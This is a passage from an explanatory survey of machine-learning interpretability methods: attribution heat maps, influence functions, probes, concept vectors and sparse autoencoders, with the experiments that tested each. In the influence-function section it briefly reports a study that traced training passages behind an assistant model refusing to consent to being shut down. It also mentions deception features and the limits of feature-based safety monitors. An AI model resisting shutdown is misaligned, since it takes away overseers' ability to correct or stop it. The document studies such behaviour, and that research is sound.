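Another experiment in the LIME paper tested whether explanations could show which of two classifiers would do better on data from a different source. Both sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first learned from the original posts and scored 94.0% on held-out ones, but it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost always in atheist ones. The second learned from posts with many of these giveaway words removed and scored 88.6%. But on web pages about religion, the second scored 69.0% and the first only 57.3%.

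People with no training in machine learning saw explanations of both classifiers side by side and were good at choosing the one that did better on the web pages, even though the other had higher held-out accuracy. This is evidence about new cases, but people only ranked two classifiers and did not predict individual answers. They also needed to know that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, whereas a misleading word like "church" would have looked like a good reason.

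In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a cue that no one had planted. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The researchers studied an older type of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors, that recognised horses well in a standard collection of 9,963 pictures. They made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through a model and divides it among the pixels. For some horse pictures, the brightest area was the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag naming the picture's source.

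About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and for years the organisers and participants of the competition that used them did not notice the tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues changed some pictures to test their suspicion. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the answer "horse", and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the answer of a neural network trained for the same task.

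The edited pictures showed that the classifier relied on the cue suggested by the heat map. The Ferrari also confirmed a prediction about a new kind of input. Lapuschkin and colleagues then grouped similar heat maps automatically, so that nobody had to look through them one by one. This revealed that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the strips of plain blue that software had added to make the pictures square. People who had inspected the heat maps by hand had missed this.

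### Networks whose basis is known

When a heat map highlights something strange, either the model relies on it or the method has made a mistake. One way to check is to remove the highlighted pixels and measure how far the model's confidence falls, which gives a faithfulness score. *The Generalizability of Explanations* (Tan, 2023) describes the common objection that the damaged pictures are unlike anything the model has learned from, so its confidence might fall because of the damage itself. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the model on damaged pictures, but the retrained model may reach the same accuracy using another feature, which would make a correct attribution of the original model look wrong.

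An alternative test is to destroy what the network has learned and see whether the explanation changes. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, and in another test they trained networks on random labels. Several methods produced heat maps that looked the same afterwards, so those maps can't have been showing what the original network learned. Passing such a test is only a minimum requirement because, as Tan points out, most outputs that depend on the model at all would pass, including many that explain nothing.

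In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) made sure they knew what their networks relied on. They labelled photographs of birds at random, so that nothing in the original pictures could help predict the labels. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, blur or colour change, to the pictures with one of the two labels. Seventy of their 100 networks scored above 95% on new pictures made this way, which they could do only by relying almost exclusively on the artefact.

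A correct attribution would put nearly all its score in the altered region. None of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP came closest, putting an average of 69% of its score in regions that covered 40% of the picture, compared with the 40% a random map would put there. The methods often found a watermark when it was present, but did worse when its absence was the reason for the answer. They were no more reliable for faint artefacts, which people are most likely to need help finding.

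Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, numbers inside a text network that set how much each word counts. They again assigned random labels, this time to beer reviews, and changed every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the rest. The network got more than 97% right, so it had to be using the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

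### Cues that nobody suspects

The horse classifier shows that a heat map can reveal an unsuspected cue, but not how often this happens. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They trained networks to associate one category with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it made the network assign more than 85% of other images to that category. They compared these networks with others for which the figure was below 10%.

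Heat maps from the networks that relied on the tag usually highlighted it when it was in the X-ray. The stripes also showed up in the maps, but the blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. Maps of X-rays without the tag gave no usable sign that the network would respond to one.

The methods also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. On hand X-rays, the four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the network that used the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for the network that ignored it. On dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that used it (0.71). The tag's sharp edges and contrast with its surroundings may be enough to produce a high score.

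They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who saw SmoothGrad heat maps and did not know about a possible cue, the median rating was 4 for the sound classifier and 3 for the defective one. The heat maps may have made people more doubtful, but did not lead them to reject the defective classifier. Telling people about possible cues did not lower its median rating.

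A suspected cue is easier to find because the analyst can choose pictures that contain it, while someone with no suspicion has to rely on chance. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, five random ones will include at least one tag 67% of the time. If only 1% have it, the chance is about 5%. An analyst who suspects a cue also knows which category to explain and can recognise what a bright area means. Someone who does not suspect a blur may not know which property of a highlighted background matters, a difficulty Colin and colleagues also suggested for the foxes.

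As Zhou and colleagues note, anyone who suspects that a model relies on a watermark can compare its answers to pictures with and without the watermark. That comparison would settle the question without a heat map. Attribution is most reliable when the analyst already suspects a cue, but the analyst can then test that cue directly. The main use of attribution is therefore to suggest cues to test.

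*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader pessimism, arguing that some of the methods may detect unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. Some of the results from Adebayo and colleagues are compatible with this view. For X-rays without the tag, three of the four methods produced different maps for the two hand X-ray networks, with a similarity below 0.4. But an analyst usually has no sound version of the network for comparison, and a difference between two maps does not identify the cue.

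### Results from 2025 and 2026

The planted-cue experiments used image classifiers that are now old, and recent work has found further problems with the explanation methods. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, examined Grad-CAM and related methods. Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation test and was the most helpful method in the later husky experiment. The researchers built a network that could not use the bottom 24% of a picture because the weights that would carry information from that area were permanently set to zero. The network still chose the right one of 1,000 categories 66.5% of the time.

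The test pictures each showed two objects of the same category, one in the part the network could see and one in the part it could not. Some were composites of two photographs and others came from an image generator. Seven of the eight methods highlighted areas in the blind part. On a scale where 0 means no highlighting there, Grad-CAM scored about 22, EigenCAM scored more than 50, and only HiResCAM scored 0. Grad-CAM combines many internal maps of the picture and gives each map a single weight, so within a map, an area that the rest of the network ignores gets the same weight as one it uses.

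These pictures differed systematically from the network's training photographs, so the experiment tested faithfulness out of distribution. Such tests are difficult with a planted cue such as a watermark, because a network that relies on the cue in familiar pictures may behave differently in unfamiliar ones. Here, the zeroed weights stop the network from using the same area in every picture, so any highlighting well inside that area is an error. HiResCAM's perfect score shows that a method can avoid this error, but a map that does so may still be wrong about the rest of the picture.

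*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When two features are strongly correlated and equally good models can rely on either, no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose the features are income and years of education, and one model relies more on income while another relies more on education. A faithful ranking must put income first for the first model and education first for the second. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking must put one feature ahead of the other.

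Someone who wants to predict one particular model's answers can give up stability and keep a feature ranking that is faithful to that model. The ranking may be wrong once the developers retrain the model, even on the same data. An average over many models would be more stable but would not describe any of them exactly.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider explanations of individual outputs "fundamentally limited" as science, though they accept that companies may need to know why a model gave a certain answer to a certain input. They want researchers to predict what models will do, and to ask why a model developed a behaviour during training. A heat map can highlight the copyright tag in a horse picture, but it does not identify the training pictures from which the classifier learned to use the tag.

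## Tracing an output to training examples

To find the basis for an extension, influence methods search the training data for the pictures that most affected the output. Suppose a network answers "camel" for a cow on a beach. The highest scores might go to camels on sand, or to brown animals in general. Either list would show which training pictures the network treated as similar to the new one, which is close to showing how it extended the category.

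These methods' scores are meant to show how the model's answer would change without a given training example. Retraining without the example would measure this directly, but it would take a separate training run for each example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the effect from the trained model, without retraining.

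### Giving one example slightly more weight

Training looks for the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ),

where L(zᵢ, θ) measures the model's error on training example zᵢ. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that the best weights θ_ε minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ). The derivation has four steps:

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.
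2. The new weights are close to the old ones, and ∇R(θ̂) = 0. The first term is therefore roughly HΔ, where Δ = θ_ε − θ̂ and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R.
3. Solving for the change in the weights gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
4. The loss on a test case changes by its own gradient multiplied by Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on the test case:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

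Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss after removal is −I/n. To explain the model's answer rather than its error, we can compute the test loss using that answer as the correct label.

The formula defines two cases as similar if changing the weights to fit one also improves the fit to the other. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set, since an example can move the weights furthest in directions that barely worsen the fit to the other examples.

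For a small example, take a model with one weight, ŷ = wx, and the loss ½(wx − y)². Its three training examples (x, y) are (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 4). The best weight is w = 12/6 = 2, and the Hessian is the average of x², which is also 2. The test case is x = 1 with a correct answer of 4. The model answers 2, so the test gradient is (2 − 4) × 1 = −2. The training example (1, 3) has a gradient of (2 − 3) × 1 = −1, so its influence is −(−2) × ½ × (−1) = −1. Removing it should therefore raise the test loss by ⅓. We can check all three estimates by refitting the model:

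| Example removed | Its gradient | Predicted change in test loss | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| (1, 3) | −1 | +0.33 | +0.42 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates have the right signs but are too small, because removing a third of the examples is a large change. The example (2, 4) has no influence because the model already fits it perfectly. A person might still choose it as the best illustration of what the model has learned.

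### Fish, dogs and four children

Koh and Liang used the scores to compare two classifiers that both recognised the same picture of a fish. One, an older type, compared pictures pixel by pixel, and its most helpful training pictures were fish that looked superficially similar. The other was a neural network whose last layer they had retrained. Its most helpful training pictures shared the distinctive features of clownfish, and some other helpful ones showed dogs. The two classifiers had extended the category "fish" in different ways.

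Koh and Liang also deliberately introduced a fault into a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its weights gave no clear sign of the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when they traced one of the mistakes to the training data, each of the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

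A third experiment tested the method by changing the training data. For each of 591 test pictures that the network had classified correctly, the researchers used influence to guide a change to one of the 1,800 training pictures, too slight for people to notice. They then retrained the network's last layer. This reversed the network's answer on 335 of the test pictures. Altering ten training pictures for each test picture reversed all but one.

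### Approximations and retraining tests

The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, too many to invert directly. Koh and Liang estimated its effect on one gradient at a time, without writing it out. A later approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.

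The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. A deep network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. Researchers therefore add a constant, called damping, to the Hessian to make it invertible, but the result no longer has the same guarantee of matching the effect of retraining.

The standard check on these estimates is to retrain the model without chosen examples and compare the predicted changes with the actual ones. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 for a network with only 2,616 weights. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reports that accuracy depended heavily on the network and how it was trained. For a very small network, the rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 when training penalised large weights and 0.508 when it did not. Widening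 a layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The estimates were also less accurate in deeper networks, and their accuracy varied widely between test cases.

Removing one example from a large training set may change an output less than changing the random seed does, so researchers now usually remove many at once. They train models on random subsets, often half the data, and check whether the attribution method ranks the resulting outputs in the right order. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test cases, is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. A score of 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relationship. *GRASP* (2026) points out that a method can get a high score and still be wrong about the size of the effects.

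Randomness in training also lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the relationship for ordinary correlation as

measured score = true score / √(1 + λ/R),

where R is the number of times researchers retrain on each subset, and λ is the variance between those runs divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. For a small image classifier, the median λ was 3.43. At that value, even a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. The seed thus affected the output on a typical picture more than the choice of which half of the data to use, which limits how much any list of training examples could explain.

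### What influenced language models in 2023

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. They took responses such as an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down, and searched part of the training text for passages that had made each response more likely.

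For the smallest model, the most influential passages often shared little with the response except words. The refusal to shut down contained the words "continue" and "existing", and two of the smallest model's top passages were about Anglican bishops in colonial America and a struggling coalition government. The largest model's top passages included a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The contrast was similar for an arithmetic problem about selling clips. One influential passage for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over clips on a lift, while one for the largest was a worked calculation of the average number of friends in a group.

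In the smallest model, English passages that had influenced an English response had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations, but their influence on the translations grew with model size. These patterns suggest that larger models extend what they learn to cases that resemble the training examples in theme and method, as well as in wording.

A training passage had almost no influence on the output unless the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the answer. This suggests that a model that has read "A is B" may be unable to complete "B is". Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported this failure in a direct test the same year.

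Grosse and colleagues compared their estimates with what happens when a trained model is trained on one more example while staying close to its existing weights and outputs, because checking them by full retraining would have taken too much compute. They warned that this comparison might miss larger reorganisations during training. They also studied the models before the further training that turns them into assistants, so the passages show where a response could have come from, but not why the finished assistant produced it.

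### Retraining scores in 2025 and 2026

Later tests of language models were discouraging at first. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They attributed this to the approximations used, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the definition of influence itself, because a change in a model's weights need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

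The strongest scores since then suggest that the approximations were a large part of the problem. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates influence without approximating the Hessian. It records the training run and works backwards through it to find how a small change in each example's weight would have altered every later step and the output. When a random 1% of the data was removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance.

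MAGIC predicts how one particular model would have turned out with different training data but the same starting weights and order of examples. Earlier methods predict the average result of retraining with new seeds. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse these two kinds of prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom's comparison favours MAGIC because they tested every method on the first kind. But that is the right kind for a hospital that wants to know about the tumour detector it already has.

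This accuracy requires a separate calculation for each output, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The training procedure also has to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and the scores fall when more of the data is removed. In the more usual test, in which GPT-2 trains on random halves of a small text collection, Vary and colleagues report an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC averaged over ten models. Training noise was low in that test, so it explains little of the shortfall. Retraining takes so much compute that such tests remain limited to small models or short fine-tuning runs.

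Yu, Wang and colleagues came closer to testing new cases in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026). They taught a language model invented rules, so they knew which documents each rule came from. Some rules sorted objects into queues by a single property, such as whether a vehicle had stalled. The researchers then asked the model about a new object of the same category, in new wording, and checked whether attribution methods ranked the documents that taught the rule above the others. No standard gradient-based method found more than 32% of those documents.

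They traced much of the failure to words that the model already predicted with confidence. If the model gives a word probability p, the usual loss multiplies its gradient by 1 − p, which is close to zero for a well-learned word. The perfectly fitted example (2, 4) lost its influence for a similar reason. Yu and colleagues removed the 1 − p factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. Averaged over all their tasks, the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

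They also retrained the model without the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and tested it on an existing set of factual questions. Accuracy fell by 30% with the usual loss and by 46% with both changes. For TRAK, a method that compresses the gradients to save memory, changing the loss increased the drop from 8% to 40%. The removed documents had affected the model's answers, whether or not a reader would have picked them.

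Simple word matching did well on the invented rules because each rule had distinctive vocabulary. But the method doesn't examine the model, so it would produce the same list for a model that had learned nothing from those documents. It can therefore find a likely source but cannot show that the model used it.

### Thousands of small contributions

A short list of influential passages may leave out most of what produced an output. Grosse and colleagues found that, for the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of total positive influence, depending on the response, and 1% of a million passages is 10,000. For eight responses they examined in the largest model, adding another copy of a single passage would rarely have raised the probability of the response by more than about 10%.

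Tracing is even harder when many documents teach the same fact. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of documents per invented fact from 1 to 50, the share that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%. Redundancy does not explain this drop. If removing one of the 50 documents changes nothing, as may happen, a low score for that document is correct, but unrelated documents should still have scored lower.

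When influence is spread over many examples, researchers can measure it for a group. For instance, they can add up the scores of all the images of camels on sand, then retrain the model without those images to check the total. The total may be inaccurate for a large group because the formula assumes a small change. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) proposed a correction that improved the estimates for linear models. Diffuse influence is also informative, because if thousands of passages each contributed a little, the model did not copy its answer from a few of them.

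### In what respect the cases are alike

A list of training images of camels on sand does not show whether the cow resembled them in its background, brown coat or four legs. Similarly, a list of training sentences about male doctors would not show whether the translation model's category was "doctor" or "man".

A partial reply is to divide influence further, among the features or words of each training example. Koh and Liang calculated how changes to the features of the four children would affect the error, and found that the feature marking them as children contributed strongly. For text, researchers can score each word separately. In one of the documents that Yu and colleagues examined, the usual loss gave the highest scores to the names of objects, while their version highlighted the words that stated the outcome. As Grosse and colleagues explain, however, the activations at one word also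 carry information from earlier words. A high score therefore does not mean that deleting the word would have the same effect.

Influence scores also do not directly predict an answer. Calculating them for a new photograph requires running the network on it, which already gives us its answer. The scores help with prediction only if a person can see what the influential examples have in common and apply it to photographs the network has not yet classified. The students in Hase and Bansal's study, who saw similar learned examples chosen by a different method, became no better at predicting answers to new inputs.

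## Concepts read from a network's activations

Researchers use concept methods to look in a network's activations for what the cow on the beach had in common with the camels on sand, which influence scores do not identify. If they find a direction that stands for "sand", they can check whether the photograph of the cow activates it. The explanation applies to other photographs only if the direction still stands for sand in those.

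### Linear probes and concept vectors

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. To build one for "sand", researchers work as follows:

1. Collect pictures with and without sand, and label them.
2. Run the network on each picture and record the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, h.
3. Find weights w and a constant b that bring p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) close to 1 for pictures with sand and close to 0 for the others.
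4. Test the formula on held-out pictures.

Training a probe does not change the network's weights. If the probe scores well, the activations contain enough information to tell whether a picture shows sand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how researchers used probes, mostly between 2016 and 2019, to look for information such as word classes and sentence length in networks' activations. They urge caution in interpreting these findings. A network may never use information that a probe can extract from it.

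A probe also learns from examples, so it has the same problem as the network. Suppose one activation is 1 when a picture shows a cow and another is 1 when it shows grass, and every cow in the probe's training pictures stands on grass. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all give every cow in those pictures a score of 1 and every camel a score of 0, but they give the cow on the beach scores of 1, 0 and ½. The network represents the animal and the ground separately, but the probe's examples do not determine which of them the probe will track.

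The weights of a probe define a direction in the activations, which researchers call a concept vector. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues used such vectors in a method called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's category "zebra", they trained a probe to separate striped pictures from random ones and took its direction, v. For each zebra picture, they calculated how fast the output for "zebra" rises as the activations move along v:

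S = ∇f(h) · v,

where f(h) is that output as a function of the activations. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. A score of 0.9 means that for 90% of them, a small step towards "striped" makes the network more confident.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, object that a network's sensitivity to a concept does not show whether the concept is necessary or sufficient for its answer. They instead erase sets of concepts from the activations and check whether the answer changes. For some pictures of deer, the network still answered correctly when they kept the concept "forest" and erased the others. This result is a good reason to test the network on deer in other settings, such as a car park. But they used a second model to derive the vector for "forest" from written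 captions, so the vector may not exactly match what the classifier detects.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought of, and nobody would have built one for the copyright tag on the horse pictures. Sparse autoencoders produce a list of candidate concepts without labels. They rest on the hypothesis that a network represents concepts as directions, and that it has many more of these directions than neurons. An autoencoder for a language model works in four steps:

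1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations x at one layer for each token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. Calculate the activity of each feature i as fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ), so that a feature is either off or positive.
3. Rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activity: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ.
4. Adjust e, c, d and b to minimise the average over all tokens of

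‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖.

The first term of this loss measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, so that only a few are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

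Minimizing the loss can merge concepts that the network keeps separate, because the loss does not measure meaning. Suppose the translation model whose training text contained only male doctors represents "doctor" and "man" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the autoencoder's training text also contains the two only together. Two separate features, each with an activity of 1, add 2λ to the loss. A single feature halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same activations with an activity of √2, which adds only 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore has a lower loss with a single "male doctor" feature. For a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, that feature would have an activity of 0.71 and reconstruct the activations as half "doctor" and half "man".

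The features thus depend on the autoencoder's training text. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites earlier evidence that autoencoders trained on out-of-distribution text often pick up artefacts of that text, which the paper calls "Fake Features". Its remedy is to train the autoencoder on text generated by the model itself.

### Naming a feature

Researchers usually name an autoencoder's features by looking at the inputs that activate each one most. Because there can be millions of features, they often give this task to a language model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies the procedure to the neurons of a model designed so that few are active at once. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini described the texts that activated the neuron most. It then used only this description to sort 20 held-out texts into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared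 with 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

This test checks predictions of a neuron's activity, not of the model's answers. The score also depends on which texts are used. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that names scored significantly lower on randomly chosen fragments alone than when the test included the fragments with the highest activity.

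People name a feature by generalizing from a sample of the texts that activate it. Someone who sees twenty such texts might label the feature "doctor" and expect it to respond to doctors in general. If all twenty texts are about men, "doctor" and "man" fit equally well, as they did for the neuron behind the Spanish article "el". Concept methods were meant to identify which rule the network had learned, but we still have to determine which rule each feature follows.

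A feature's name can be wrong because the feature is active when the named concept is absent, or because it is inactive when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues tested for the first error by asking Claude 3 Opus, another language model, to rate how well a feature's name matched about 1,000 texts that activated it. For four features with straightforward names, the texts with the strongest activations matched well, and those with weaker activations matched less well. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, was weakly active for other San Francisco landmarks. The second error was harder to measure because there is no unbiased way to generate everything a name covers. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues confirmed that the bridge feature responded strongly to the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages. A monitor that used a feature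 to detect dangerous requests would need much stronger evidence of this kind, because it would miss any dangerous request that didn't activate the feature.

They named some of their features more carefully. One was active on a misspelled variable in a Python program. It could have been a feature for Python, typing errors or mistakes in code, so they tried inputs that would distinguish these possibilities. The feature responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages but not to a misspelling in English prose, which ruled out the first two names. It also responded to division by zero, which involves no misspelling. They settled on errors in code, but added that they had not shown that the feature covers all such errors. They needed several test cases to name this one feature out of a million.

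Automatic descriptions of features can be badly wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a feature that was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" but distinguished Italian examples from others with an AUC of 0.989. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

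### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the name given to a neuron can depend on the sample of sentences used to choose it. They ran BERT, a language model from 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. They then picked neurons in the last layer and, for each neuron, read the ten sentences from a collection that activated it most.

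On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to stand for questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear and convincing name for the neuron, but that name would not have fit the other two.

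Other neurons behaved similarly, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. Two people independently looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were chosen at random. Both found one in 80% of the sets that came from neurons and in 14% of the random sets. But both also found one in 82% of the sets that came from random directions in the activations, which there was no reason to think were meaningful.

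Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so they form clusters, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences farthest in any direction are therefore often neighbours that resemble one another, whether or not the direction represents what they share. In another collection, a different cluster lies farthest in the same direction. The people judging the sentences also differed in how readily they saw patterns.

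Some directions did keep their meaning. For example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer in the Quora questions as neuron 275 became more active. In the novels, 27% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall of this kind. Only 1.9% did so in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce. The illusion also may not affect certain kinds of neuron. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which drew its examples from a mixture of sources, suggests that neurons that promote one particular next word are likely to behave consistently, but it studied these neurons only when they were maximally active.

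Using several collections of text helps because the songs, dates and briefcases rule out names for a concept that a single collection could not. A picture of a cow on a beach helps in the same way, by separating the cow from its usual background. A researcher can still be wrong about a fifth collection, and a model's users may supply text unlike any of the collections.

### From text to pictures

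The most encouraging evidence that features keep their meaning comes from Templeton and colleagues. They trained their autoencoders only on the model's activations from text, yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to pictures of the bridge. A feature for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, responded to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. They describe image activations as "dramatically off-distribution" for the autoencoder. Features often responded both to general discussion of a concept, such as security flaws, and to examples of it in code.

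The feature's response to pictures is partly due to the model, since Claude 3 Sonnet can process images. If a photograph of the bridge and a sentence about it produce similar activations, any direction that tracks the sentence will probably track the photograph too. This makes the result more relevant here, because the feature revealed how the model extended a category from words to images. Someone who knew the feature only from text could have predicted that a picture of the bridge would activate it, but the hidden cameras would have been harder to predict from the name.

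Templeton and colleagues hoped that interpretability could become a "test set for safety", showing whether models that appear safe in training will be safe in use. They acknowledged that this requires the analysis to hold off-distribution, and called their observations very preliminary. They chose which features to discuss in detail, so their examples do not show how often a name based on a feature's response to text also fits its response to images. They also warned that a model can represent lies, or be able to lie, without lying. A feature for deception may be active because the model is about to deceive someone or because it is summarising a spy novel. Predicting the output also requires causal tests of how the rest of the network uses the feature.

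### The same network with different features

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can learn mostly different features, which is evidence against treating those features as the network's own concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both saw the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed. The researchers paired the features of the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. They found that 42% of the features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

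Among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had accurate names, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A feature's absence from one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. Earlier studies, which used fewer features and a different autoencoder design, had found that more than 90% of features were shared, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the older design is more stable. Biderman and colleagues cite the features' dependence on the random seed as a reason not to treat an autoencoder as a stand-in for the model.

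Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, make the disagreement look less serious. They found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The other features have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare details of wording. Groups of these unstable features also span much the same space in each run, even though the individual features differ. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), features also become more reproducible with more training data, although autoencoders can work well with far less than usual.

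In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the check that Adebayo and colleagues had used on heat maps. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the resulting activations, and had a language model name 100 features from each autoencoder. The language model then tried to identify which words in a text activated each feature, using the feature's name. For the largest Pythia model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions were similar. In a control where a word had different random activations each time it appeared, the scores were close to chance.

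The names fit the features in the random networks because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. A feature can therefore respond reliably to "lion" although the network has learned nothing about lions. A high score shows that a name fits the feature's activity, but this activity may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while those in the later layers of trained networks were less tied to particular words, a difference the score missed. The gap in naming scores between trained and random networks was wider for smaller models.

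### Features and probes on shifted data

If a feature stands for a real concept of the network, a classifier built from a few features should be less likely to pick up spurious cues than one that can use every activation. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. They selected the features whose average activity differed most between the two answers and trained a classifier on them. Adding these classifiers to five standard methods, and choosing the best for each task on validation data, slightly lowered average performance. The feature-based classifiers also did not consistently help when training examples were few, unbalanced or wrongly labelled.

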